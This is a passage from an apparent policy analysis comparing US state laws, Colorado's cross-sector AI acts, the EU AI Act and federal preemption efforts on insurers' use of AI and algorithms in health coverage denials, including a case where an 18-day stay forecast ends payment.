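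Indiana's law focuses on *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. It also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims without human review (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*).

The table compares these laws with two that do not mention AI, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) and a 2017 Arkansas act. The Illinois, Indiana and Arkansas entries rely on summaries, mainly Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide. A dash means the text or summary contains no specific provision, though general insurance penalties may still apply, as they do in Indiana according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

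| Law and start date | Who may deny | Can AI be the sole basis? | Individual records | Disclosure of AI use | Inspection | Reporting | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | Physician or other competent licensed professional | No; software may not deny at all | Tool and reviewer must use them | In written policies, public on request | Tool open to inspection | — | Penalty for each failure by a health plan |
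| Illinois HB 2472, January 2025 | Clinical peer | No | — | — | — | — | — |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | Physician, dentist or other licensed provider | No; software may not deny even "partly" | — | — | At any time | — | — |
| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | Physician, or a panel with a physician on it | No; software may not deny at all | Tool must use them | In plans filed with the regulator | Tool open to inspection | Quarterly, on software used in denials | — |
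| Washington SB 5395, June 2026 | Physician or other licensed professional | No | Tool and reviewer must use them | — | Policies open to audit | Yearly share of denials involving AI | — |
| Indiana HB 1271, July 2026 | — | No, for downcoding | Reviewer must check them before downcoding | When AI is used to deny or downcode | — | — | Existing penalties |
| Alabama SB 63, October 2026 | Physician or other competent professional | No | Insurer must use them | In policies and procedures | — | Yearly certification | Correction plan; for repeated patterns, up to $5,000 or loss of license |
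| Utah SB 319, January 2027 | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | No, nor can any other outside source | — | To regulator, doctors, enrollees and public | — | Denials and appeals, whatever the tool | — |
| Georgia SB 444, January 2027 | Clinical peer must take part | No | — | — | — | — | — |
| Colorado HB 26-1139, January 2027 | Competent licensed professional must approve | No | Tool must use them | To state agencies | Insurer must keep audit logs | — | — |
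| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 (no mention of AI) | Medical director | No, nor can any other outside source | Director reviews each denial individually | — | — | — | — |
| Arkansas, 2017 (no mention of AI) | Physician licensed in Arkansas | No, in effect | — | — | — | — | — |

### What naming AI adds

The laws agree most on who may deny care and whether AI can be the sole basis for a denial, and naming AI adds least on these points. Under the Arkansas act, a qualified employee may approve a prior authorization request but only a physician may deny one, so software cannot issue a denial on its own. Holland & Knight lists about 20 other jurisdictions with comparable rules that do not mention AI, and Missouri's dates from 1997. *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, Mary Kwei's 2026 presentation for Maryland's insurance regulator, notes that the state had such a rule before it passed HB 820.

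An earlier version of Arizona's HB 2175 would have barred insurers from using AI to deny a claim or request on grounds of medical judgment. The final version drops the ban and instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. State law already required a medical director to make and sign prior authorization denials, according to a summary for the Arizona Legislature (2025), so the bill mainly adds the standard of independence and extends the medical director's role to claims for care already given.

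Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) presents the law as an AI law, although its wording is general. The general wording may well be better for an individual patient, since an insurer would break the law if a medical director signed a batch of PxDx denials without opening the files.

But the Arizona rule gives the regulator no new way to learn that this is happening, because it does not require insurers to keep logs, file reports or show anyone their software. An AI clause is therefore useful mostly for requiring testing, reporting and inspection, and current provisions on all three have gaps.

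Testing is the least developed of these duties. California, Maryland, Washington, Colorado and Alabama require insurers to review their tools for accuracy, but none of these laws defines accuracy, and the most obvious measure, how closely forecasts match actual stays, can mislead. Alder's 18-day forecast missed the stays of the five past patients it was based on by an average of 7.2 days. If the two who stayed longest had left when payment stopped on day 18, the average miss would have been 3.6 days. The tool would look twice as accurate only because the plan had acted on its forecast. A better test is how many patients still needed skilled care when payment stopped, which requires clinicians to read a sample of files.

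The new reports could mislead in a similar way. Washington insurers must report their total requests, approvals and denials each year, along with the percentage of denials that involved AI, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and denies 1,000 of them, 900 with the help of AI, so it reports 90%. If AI handled 9,000 of the requests, the denial rate was 10% with AI and 10% without it, which is no cause for alarm. If AI handled only 4,500 requests, the rates were 20% with AI and under 2% without it. To distinguish these cases, the regulator also needs to know how many *approved* requests AI handled.

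Maryland added a more useful trigger in 2026 through a second law, HB 1563. According to Holland & Knight, an insurer must give reasons and describe how it investigated if its denials for a type of service grow by 10% in a year or 25% in three years. An increase from 2,000 nursing home denials to 2,200 the next year would qualify. The rule would catch a sudden rise in denials whether the cause was a new tool or a new medical director, but it would miss a tool that has been wrong at a steady rate for years.

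### Relabeling the tool

An insurer might escape an AI clause by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its software isn't AI. Whether the argument would succeed depends on the wording of each statute.

An insurer's argument that AI statutes do not cover PxDx would fail in California and Maryland, where most of the duties apply to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". It would probably fail in Indiana too, because the law there covers any automated process. The outcome is less certain in Texas. The statute there defines an algorithm as any computerized set of steps, which fits PxDx, but the ban covers only algorithms that use "data-based analytics" to make or recommend decisions. An insurer could argue that looking up two codes in a list is not analytics.

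The argument would succeed most easily in Alabama. Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) covered AI, algorithms and other software tools when it was introduced, but as passed it covers only AI, which it defines as a system that can improve from experience "without significant human oversight". PxDx is outside that definition, and a forecasting tool that improves only when staff add new patient records might be too. The Alabama Legislature also removed a provision that would have let doctors and enrollees see denial rates on request.

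Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) imposes detailed duties, including audits and performance reviews, on the use of AI, which it defines as machine learning and related technologies. It separately forbids insurers from using algorithms of any kind to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. An insurer that stopped calling its tool AI would avoid those duties but would still need a clinician to make the denial.

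Colorado's approach leaves organizations more room to avoid the duties. It borrows its definition of AI from the state's general AI law, and an amendment removed the words "or algorithm's" from two places in the bill. The enacted text still mentions an algorithm's criteria once, but this probably has little effect because the duties apply only to organizations that use an AI system.

Legislatures can easily close this gap by regulating software in general, as California did. But a broad definition also covers simple, harmless programs, which insurers must then document and review.

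### Adding a nominal reviewer

Insurers can also avoid the rules by keeping the tool and having a doctor sign whatever it recommends. A "sole basis" rule is weak protection against this, since an insurer can say that the doctor's signature was part of the basis. Georgia's requirement that a clinical peer "participates" in the review is not much stronger, although the law also bars software from overriding the peer's judgment.

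Texas came close to adopting a much stricter rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, as introduced, used the sole-basis test. A later version, in the Texas Legislature's records, forbade reviewers to use an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. Under that version, reviewers could not have used a forecast when considering a denial. The final law forbids using such a system to "make, wholly or partly," a denial. This wording doesn't settle whether a system may recommend a denial that a doctor then adopts. A patient could argue that the recommendation is part of making the decision, and the insurer could answer that lawmakers deleted "suggest" and "recommend" from the ban.

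Some laws specify what the review must involve. California and Washington list what the reviewer must consider, and Arizona requires an individual review with independent judgment. These duties are harder to satisfy with a signature alone, but enforcing them requires proof that the reviewer skipped the work. California makes proof slightly easier to get by requiring an insurer's denial letter to the doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A doctor who calls and finds that the reviewer knows nothing about the patient has evidence for a complaint. Colorado's audit logs could provide better evidence if they recorded how long each reviewer had the file open, but the statute does not specify that.

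Arizona dropped two possible checks on claim denials. The earlier House version of HB 2175 would have made it unprofessional conduct for a health professional to deny a claim without reviewing it individually, whether or not AI was involved. That would have given reviewers a personal reason to refuse to approve denials in batches. A separate 2025 law ended the requirement that the medical director sign the written denial. Insurers must still keep internal records that identify the director responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

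Alabama's law makes it easiest for insurers to comply only on paper. It requires a competent professional to make every denial and requires insurers to certify each year that their AI does not rely on a group dataset. Read literally, that condition would rule out nearly any model trained on past patients. But an attestation by the insurer's representative satisfies these requirements if the representative reasonably relied on internal policies and outside vendors. An insurer could then meet its duties by repeating what the vendor told it. The state can still act when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but it would have to find those grounds outside the attestation.

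### The federal proposal

In November 2024, CMS proposed adding an AI provision to its own rules that would have required Medicare Advantage plans to ensure equitable services, whether provided "from humans or automated systems", according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The provision would have strengthened the weakest part of CMS's earlier memo, which only advised plans to check their tools for bias. A plan whose software cut off therapy sooner for one group of patients than for another with the same needs would have broken a Medicare Advantage rule as well as civil rights law. But the proposal set a standard for outcomes and did not itself require plans to report their tools or file test results, so it would have given CMS less advance warning than Maryland's law gives its commissioner.

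CMS left the provision out of the final rule in April 2025. It acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it would keep considering whether further rulemaking was appropriate, so it postponed the idea without arguing against it. A new administration that favored deregulation had taken office between the proposal and the final rule, which probably influenced the decision, although CMS did not mention it.

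California had enacted SB 1120 before CMS made its proposal, and the bills in Maryland and Texas were already under way when CMS dropped it, so the federal pause cannot explain these earlier laws. RISE Health suggests that states saw the pause as an opportunity to act, which may be true of the 2026 laws.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of these AI clauses. Most are very new, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah do not take effect until January 2027. Maryland has had more time than most. Its insurers first had to use a reporting form with the new AI field for the report due on January 30, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. Kwei's presentation describes a public dashboard of denials by company and service, and a pilot of an NAIC tool for examining insurers' AI systems, but no enforcement case.

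KFF describes a settlement over bulk automated denials that compensated enrollees, but the Department of Labor reached it under existing law. So far there is little evidence that AI clauses lead to better enforcement, and that will not change until a regulator uses its inspection powers and publishes what it finds.

Penalties may also be too small to change insurers' behavior. Alabama can fine an insurer up to $5,000 for a violation frequent enough to amount to a general business practice. If a state treated a year of denials for the nerve test that Cigna added to PxDx as a single violation, the maximum fine would be about 0.2% of the $2.4 million that Cigna's staff expected to save. Suspending or revoking an insurer's license would be a far bigger threat, but a state would hesitate to do this to a company that covers many of its residents. California's penalties apply to each failure, so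 an insurer that uses a bad tool on more patients risks larger total penalties.

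## The case for AI laws that cover many sectors

An insurance commissioner can demand to see an insurer's forecasting tool, but usually has little power over the company that built it and none over a landlord or employer that uses similar software. Supporters of cross-sector AI laws want one statute that covers insurers, developers, landlords and employers. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The European Union's AI Act is taking effect in stages.

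### Why supporters want one law

Employers use software to rank job applicants, lenders use it to score borrowers, and landlords use it to screen tenants. Supporters argue that these tools fail people in much the same way coverage algorithms do. An applicant may not know that software was involved, or that it has wrong information about her, and the employee who is supposed to check the output may simply accept it. If the failures are alike, a legislature can address them in one law instead of writing a clause for each industry or waiting for each agency to notice the problem.

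Sector agencies also leave gaps. CMS advises plans to test their software for bias but does not require it. Its coverage rules bind the plans, so the vendors that build the forecasting software have no duties to patients under those rules.

Duties on developers matter most when a harm can be seen only across many cases. Suppose a vendor's tool forecasts stays for 2,000 patients, half of whom had a disability before their injury. On the day the tool predicted their stay would end, 300 of the 1,000 disabled patients still need skilled care, compared with 150 of the other 1,000. Each patient sees only her own notice. If ten insurers share the tool, each has about a tenth of the cases and may not notice the difference either. The vendor is best placed to find it, but benefit law does not require the vendor to check.

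A law that covers many sectors, however, cannot rely on a definition of the right decision, because no statute sets out who deserves a job or an apartment the way Medicare law sets out who qualifies for a nursing stay. Cross-sector laws therefore focus on discrimination and decision procedures, which are common to all these fields. If a forecast led to every patient's stay ending four days too early and harmed all groups equally, a ban on discrimination would not prohibit this, and patients would have to rely on their procedural rights.

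### Colorado's 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before its February 1, 2026 start date, according to National Law Review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* focuses on *high-risk* AI systems, which make a *consequential decision* or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets a job, a loan, housing, education, health care, insurance, legal help or an essential government service. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could change the outcome. A forecast of an 18-day stay would meet that test if a reviewer consulted it before ending payment.

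The act required *developers*, who build or substantially modify these systems, and *deployers*, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*. It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. The duty did not cover errors that affected everyone equally.

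Deployers also had to run a risk management program and complete an *impact assessment* for each high-risk system, at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, known limitations, any performance measures and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer that knew about the gap between disabled and other patients would have had to record it and explain what it had done to reduce it. A deployer that met the act's requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

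The act placed duties on developers that the insurance AI clauses lack. A developer had to document for its customers how it had tested the system for discrimination. If it learned that a system in use had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had to tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days, so all ten insurers in the example would have received the warning.

The act required the deployer to notify the affected person before the decision. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the main reasons, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and what data the system had processed. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

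Health insurers would have owed patients almost none of this, even though the act named insurance as a covered field. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* treated an insurer as "in full compliance" if it was subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of the state's insurance law and the commissioner's rules under that section. It extended the same treatment to developers of AI systems that insurers use. According to Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024), the original bill would have put insurers under two regulators, and the firm and other insurance lobbyists got most of the industry exempted.

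The lobbyists had a reasonable argument, because Colorado had already regulated insurers' algorithms in 2021. Section 10-3-1104.9 prohibits unfair discrimination through insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. But a ban on discrimination does not require an insurer to tell a patient that software forecast the length of her stay, or to give her an explanation or a new review. The exemption therefore removed the protections in the 2024 act that would have helped her most.

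### The lawsuit and the replacement

Colorado lawmakers tried to revise the state's AI act but at first agreed only to delay it until June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. It argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

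The equal protection claim concerned an exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which left out the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI argued that this exception wrote discrimination into law. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and argued that deployers facing liability would adjust their systems by demographic group whenever results differed. The act's defenders could reply that it covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, and so relied on existing civil rights law. No court has ruled on either argument.

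On April 27, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until the court ruled on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. The bar also covers any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session.

Senators introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and Polis signed it on May 14.

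The effort to replace the 2024 act began before xAI's lawsuit. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill dated March, already proposed to repeal the act and reenact it in a different form. The lawsuit and the June 30 start date may have added urgency, and the lawsuit may also have influenced the final wording.

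### What the 2026 act drops and keeps

The new act omits the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk management programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk notes. Developers no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general, but they must still tell their customers about a system's known limitations and risks. A developer that discovered the gap between disabled and other patients would therefore probably have to disclose it to the insurers, but the state might never learn of it.

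The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps four protections for individuals, in changed form:

- A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology in a consequential decision, though a prominent public posting is enough.
- Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the categories and sources of personal data it used.
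- The person can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.
- The person can ask for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Because the right to correction is limited, a patient could have the software's record corrected if it wrongly listed her as living with family, but she could not use that right to change its 18-day forecast of her stay.

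The act sets a demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the system's output and not default to it. A doctor who signed batches of denials without opening the files would fail several of these requirements.

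The new act also covers more kinds of software. The 2024 act applied to systems that *infer* how to produce an output, and Cigna could have argued that a fixed list of codes does not do this. The 2026 act applies to *automated decision-making technology*, which includes any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information that helps someone make a decision about an individual. PxDx fits that definition. The output must still "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor.

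California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day, set a higher threshold. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a business uses the output without human involvement, and they do not list insurance as a covered field. If a qualified reviewer properly analyzed each case, California's rules would not cover the tool, but Colorado's still would.

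### Health insurers under the new act

The new act's definition of the insurance field includes coverage and claims adjudication, so it describes a denied nursing stay more directly than the 2024 act did. A later section exempts most health insurers in two ways. First, an insurer subject to the 2021 discrimination law is treated as complying with the act in its insurance business. Second, most of the act does not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and these include health plans.

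The second exemption extends to a covered entity's business associates for the services they provide to it. A vendor that processes patient records for a health plan is normally a business associate, so the act's duties on developers would not apply to the company that produces the forecast either.

A covered entity must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The act's rules on liability for discrimination also remain, including one that voids contract terms that let a vendor or its customer avoid paying for its own discrimination. But under this act, a patient whose insurer stopped paying on day 18 would get no individual explanation or new review.

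Colorado's act returns the question to the insurance commissioner, who may write new rules on what insurers must tell consumers, so patients may still get an explanation through insurance law. Holland & Knight (2026) also describes special provisions for lenders and schools. A lender, for example, can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as it also meets the new act's requirements. Colorado's experience suggests that a cross-sector law tends to acquire separate provisions for sectors that already have regulators.

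### Rules and enforcement before January 2027

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by then. His office published draft rules on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the August draft included detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review.

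Consumer and business groups both objected to the draft rules. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, joined two other consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules apply no earlier than 12 months after publication. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the office later.

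The court order delays enforcement further. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts the rules in final form to file its motion, and he cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on it. If he adopted the rules on December 15, xAI could file as late as January 12. If the court then ruled on February 15, he could not investigate or penalize any violation that occurred on or before March 1, even if he had won. The order could block enforcement for much longer, since it sets no deadline for the ruling.

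xAI will probably have to change its case, because the new act drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the exception for diversity. Its arguments about compelled speech and interstate commerce could still apply to the notices and explanations.

Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would depend on the attorney general's office, because patients and applicants cannot sue under the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering seven fields, from hiring to housing.

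### Two Colorado laws from the same session

In its 2026 session, the legislature cut back the cross-sector law and passed HB 26-1139, which requires audit logs and professional approval of denials when insurers use AI in utilization review. This could suggest that narrow AI laws last longer than broad ones.

Breadth probably did hurt the 2024 act, because it gave employers, lenders and technology companies a shared reason to object. Even the narrower replacement drew complaints from business groups in technology, banking and other industries, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The 2021 insurance law, which also targets discrimination by algorithms, is still in force, and this too suggests that breadth hurt the 2024 act.

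But the two 2026 outcomes are weak evidence for a general rule. HB 26-1139 does not take effect until January 2027 either, so insurers have not yet borne its costs. The laws also differ in content. xAI and the Justice Department attacked the cross-sector act's duty to prevent unequal results, while HB 26-1139 deals mainly with records and professional review. An insurance law with a similar duty and a similar exception might have drawn a similar lawsuit. Pressure from health insurers probably does not explain the different outcomes, since the cross-sector act exempted most of them from the start.

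HB 26-1139, the utilization review law, takes its definition of AI from the general AI law, but SB 26-189 defines automated decision-making technology, not AI. The legislature may need to fix the reference, or insurers could dispute which tools HB 26-1139 covers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its duties to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes policing, hiring and credit scoring, and two entries concern health coverage.

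Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care. It also covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Point 5(c) covers AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

A public health insurance fund that used a forecast to end a nursing stay would probably come under point 5(a), because that would be using AI to reduce a public benefit. A private insurer that administers a compulsory public scheme might also come under it if it acts on behalf of the authorities, which depends on how each country organizes its health system.

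An ordinary claim denial by a private insurer probably falls outside both entries. Forecasting a patient's stay could be called risk assessment, but in insurance "risk assessment and pricing" normally means deciding whom to insure and at what premium. The act's preamble supports this reading, since it mentions financial exclusion as one of the dangers. So does the wording of 5(a), where the drafters expressly covered the reduction or withdrawal of a benefit, which they did not do in 5(c). The European Commission can add uses to the list, so it could include private claims decisions later without a new act.

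Calling the tool a guide would give a vendor some protection, because the classification depends on the purpose the developer intends. A vendor could market a forecast for discharge planning only, but if a health fund then used it to cut off benefits, the fund could take on the developer's obligations under Article 25. The act also exempts some listed systems that perform only preparatory or narrow tasks, but not if they profile people, as a tool that predicts an individual's recovery from her personal data almost certainly does. PxDx would probably fall outside the act, because the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

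Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and document their systems. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell those affected that it is in use. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

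Most of these duties do not apply yet. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027. Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, are due to start on August 2, 2028.

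A patient with a private policy would rely on the EU's data protection law, which also covers many sectors. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied it to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily, so the rule can cover software even when a person nominally makes the final decision.

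### One denied stay under three laws

Suppose the 60-year-old Colorado patient with the same fracture as Ruth Alder is covered by a state-regulated health insurer that stops paying on day 18 because of a forecast. The table shows what each law would give her. The rows after the first show what an organization without an exemption would owe, and the EU column shows what would apply if she were in Europe.

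| | Colorado's 2024 act (never took effect) | Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind her health insurer? | No, it treats the insurer as compliant | Only to give a general notice | Yes in a public scheme; probably not under a private policy |
| Warning before the decision | Individual notice | Public posting is enough | Notice that it uses a high-risk system |
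| Explanation of the denial | Main reasons, the AI system's contribution, and the data | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days | AI system's role and main elements of the decision, on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of the forecast | Under data protection law |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | Staff must oversee the system; no individual right of appeal |
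| Duty to look for discrimination | Yearly review and impact assessment | None | Developer must examine its data for bias; public bodies must assess effects on rights |

The 2024 act would have helped her most if it had applied to her insurer. An explanation that the forecast was the main reason for the denial would be strong evidence in an ordinary insurance appeal, where a reviewer could compare the 18 days with her medical notes. In Europe, a patient in a public scheme could use an Article 86 explanation in the same way.

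None of the three laws requires the insurer to keep paying while she waits, and none defines when a patient still needs skilled care. Even without the exemptions, the 2026 act would let the insurer explain a day-16 decision as late as day 46, four weeks after payment stopped.

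## The case for one national standard and few state rules

xAI and the Justice Department attacked one Colorado law, but the Trump administration's broader view is that states should write very few AI rules of any kind. Many insurers and technology companies agree. They would prefer a single light federal standard, with general consumer law to deal with abuse.

### Cost, speed and waste

An insurer that uses one forecasting tool in Maryland, Washington and Alabama must send Maryland quarterly reports, Washington yearly figures and Alabama a yearly certification. The three states also define the software they regulate differently.

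In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, said that complying with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, another insurers' trade group, called for a "consistent, national approach". Neither estimated the cost of complying with differing state laws. Preempting state AI laws would leave much of the patchwork in place, because states already have different rules on who may deny care and how patients appeal, and those rules apply whether or not the insurer uses AI.

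The argument about speed is stronger. Software can approve a clear request in minutes, and some state duties apply even to tools that can only approve. An insurer that has to document and test such a tool in a dozen states may delay using it, and patients would then wait longer for care that nobody disputes.

Supporters also argue that automated review catches wasteful care. Hospitals and doctors also use AI, and KFF notes that software that writes up patient visits can help them choose billing codes that pay more. If they automate and insurers don't, premiums could rise. KFF says it is still unclear how the tools on both sides affect total costs.

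Existing law can address abuse. All 50 states ban unfair or deceptive business practices, and some let consumers sue. The Department of Labor reached its settlement over bulk automated denials without an AI statute.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out three complaints. Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, with Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as the example. And some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Trump gave agencies several tasks:

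- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws and to make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
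- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once Commerce had published its list.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The other agencies missed their March 11 deadlines, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026). Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that Commerce had still not published its list by June 22 (WLF, 2026).

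The order does not cancel any state law. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the task force must go to court to have any real effect. The firm expected Commerce to refer a law first, but the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado without waiting for a list. Jung counts the halt to Colorado's enforcement as the task force's first win, which is generous because the parties agreed to the halt and the court never ruled on the arguments. Jung also doubts that litigation will be enough, because each lawsuit covers one law and may take years.

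The FTC proposed its policy on July 1 and took comments until July 31. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that the agency held that complying with Colorado's anti-discrimination law could violate the FTC Act. Colorado had repealed that law by then, Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

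### The framework and the bills in Congress

In March 2026 the administration sent Congress its recommendations for a statute, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave supervision to existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator. States would keep three kinds of power:

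- enforcing general laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud;
- zoning for data centers and other AI infrastructure;
- setting rules for the state's own use of AI, which would probably let a state keep AI terms in its Medicaid contracts.

States could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI.

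That last limit matters most for coverage decisions. A rule like Arkansas's, which lets only physicians issue denials, would survive because it applies whether or not an insurer uses AI. Maryland's quarterly performance review is more vulnerable, because a nurse or doctor could make the same recommendation without anyone having to test a tool. The framework would therefore most threaten testing, reporting and inspection duties, where AI clauses add most to older law. Maryland could argue that its review is not an "undue" burden, and the wording is loose enough to allow that.

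KFF found no recommendation specific to health care or claims review in the White House framework, and the White House has not proposed a national standard for coverage software to replace state rules. Such a standard could be better than state rules, since Congress can regulate the self-funded plans that states mostly cannot.

Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would override state laws that conflict with it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a narrower proposal in June, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would block states from regulating AI model development for three years but, according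 to Jung, expressly exempts state laws on deploying and using AI. State duties on insurers that use coverage algorithms should therefore survive it.

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, Congress looked unlikely to pass any of these measures before the midterms, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

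### What insurers promised and delivered

Supporters of light regulation can also point to six voluntary commitments on prior authorization that insurers covering about 260 million people made in June 2025. The table lists these commitments alongside the results insurers have reported, mainly in *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators by AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA).

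| Commitment | Due | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Require prior authorization less often | January 2026 | About 11% fewer prior authorizations in 2026 |
| Honor a previous plan's authorization for 90 days | January 2026 | Insurers say they do; no figures |
| Explain denials and appeals clearly | January 2026 | Insurers say they have improved; no figures |
| Have a clinician review denials made on clinical grounds | Already in effect | Insurers describe it as existing practice |
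| Answer at least 80% of approvals in real time | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Use common electronic submissions | 2027 | Not yet due; Aetna reports 88% of its volume standardized |

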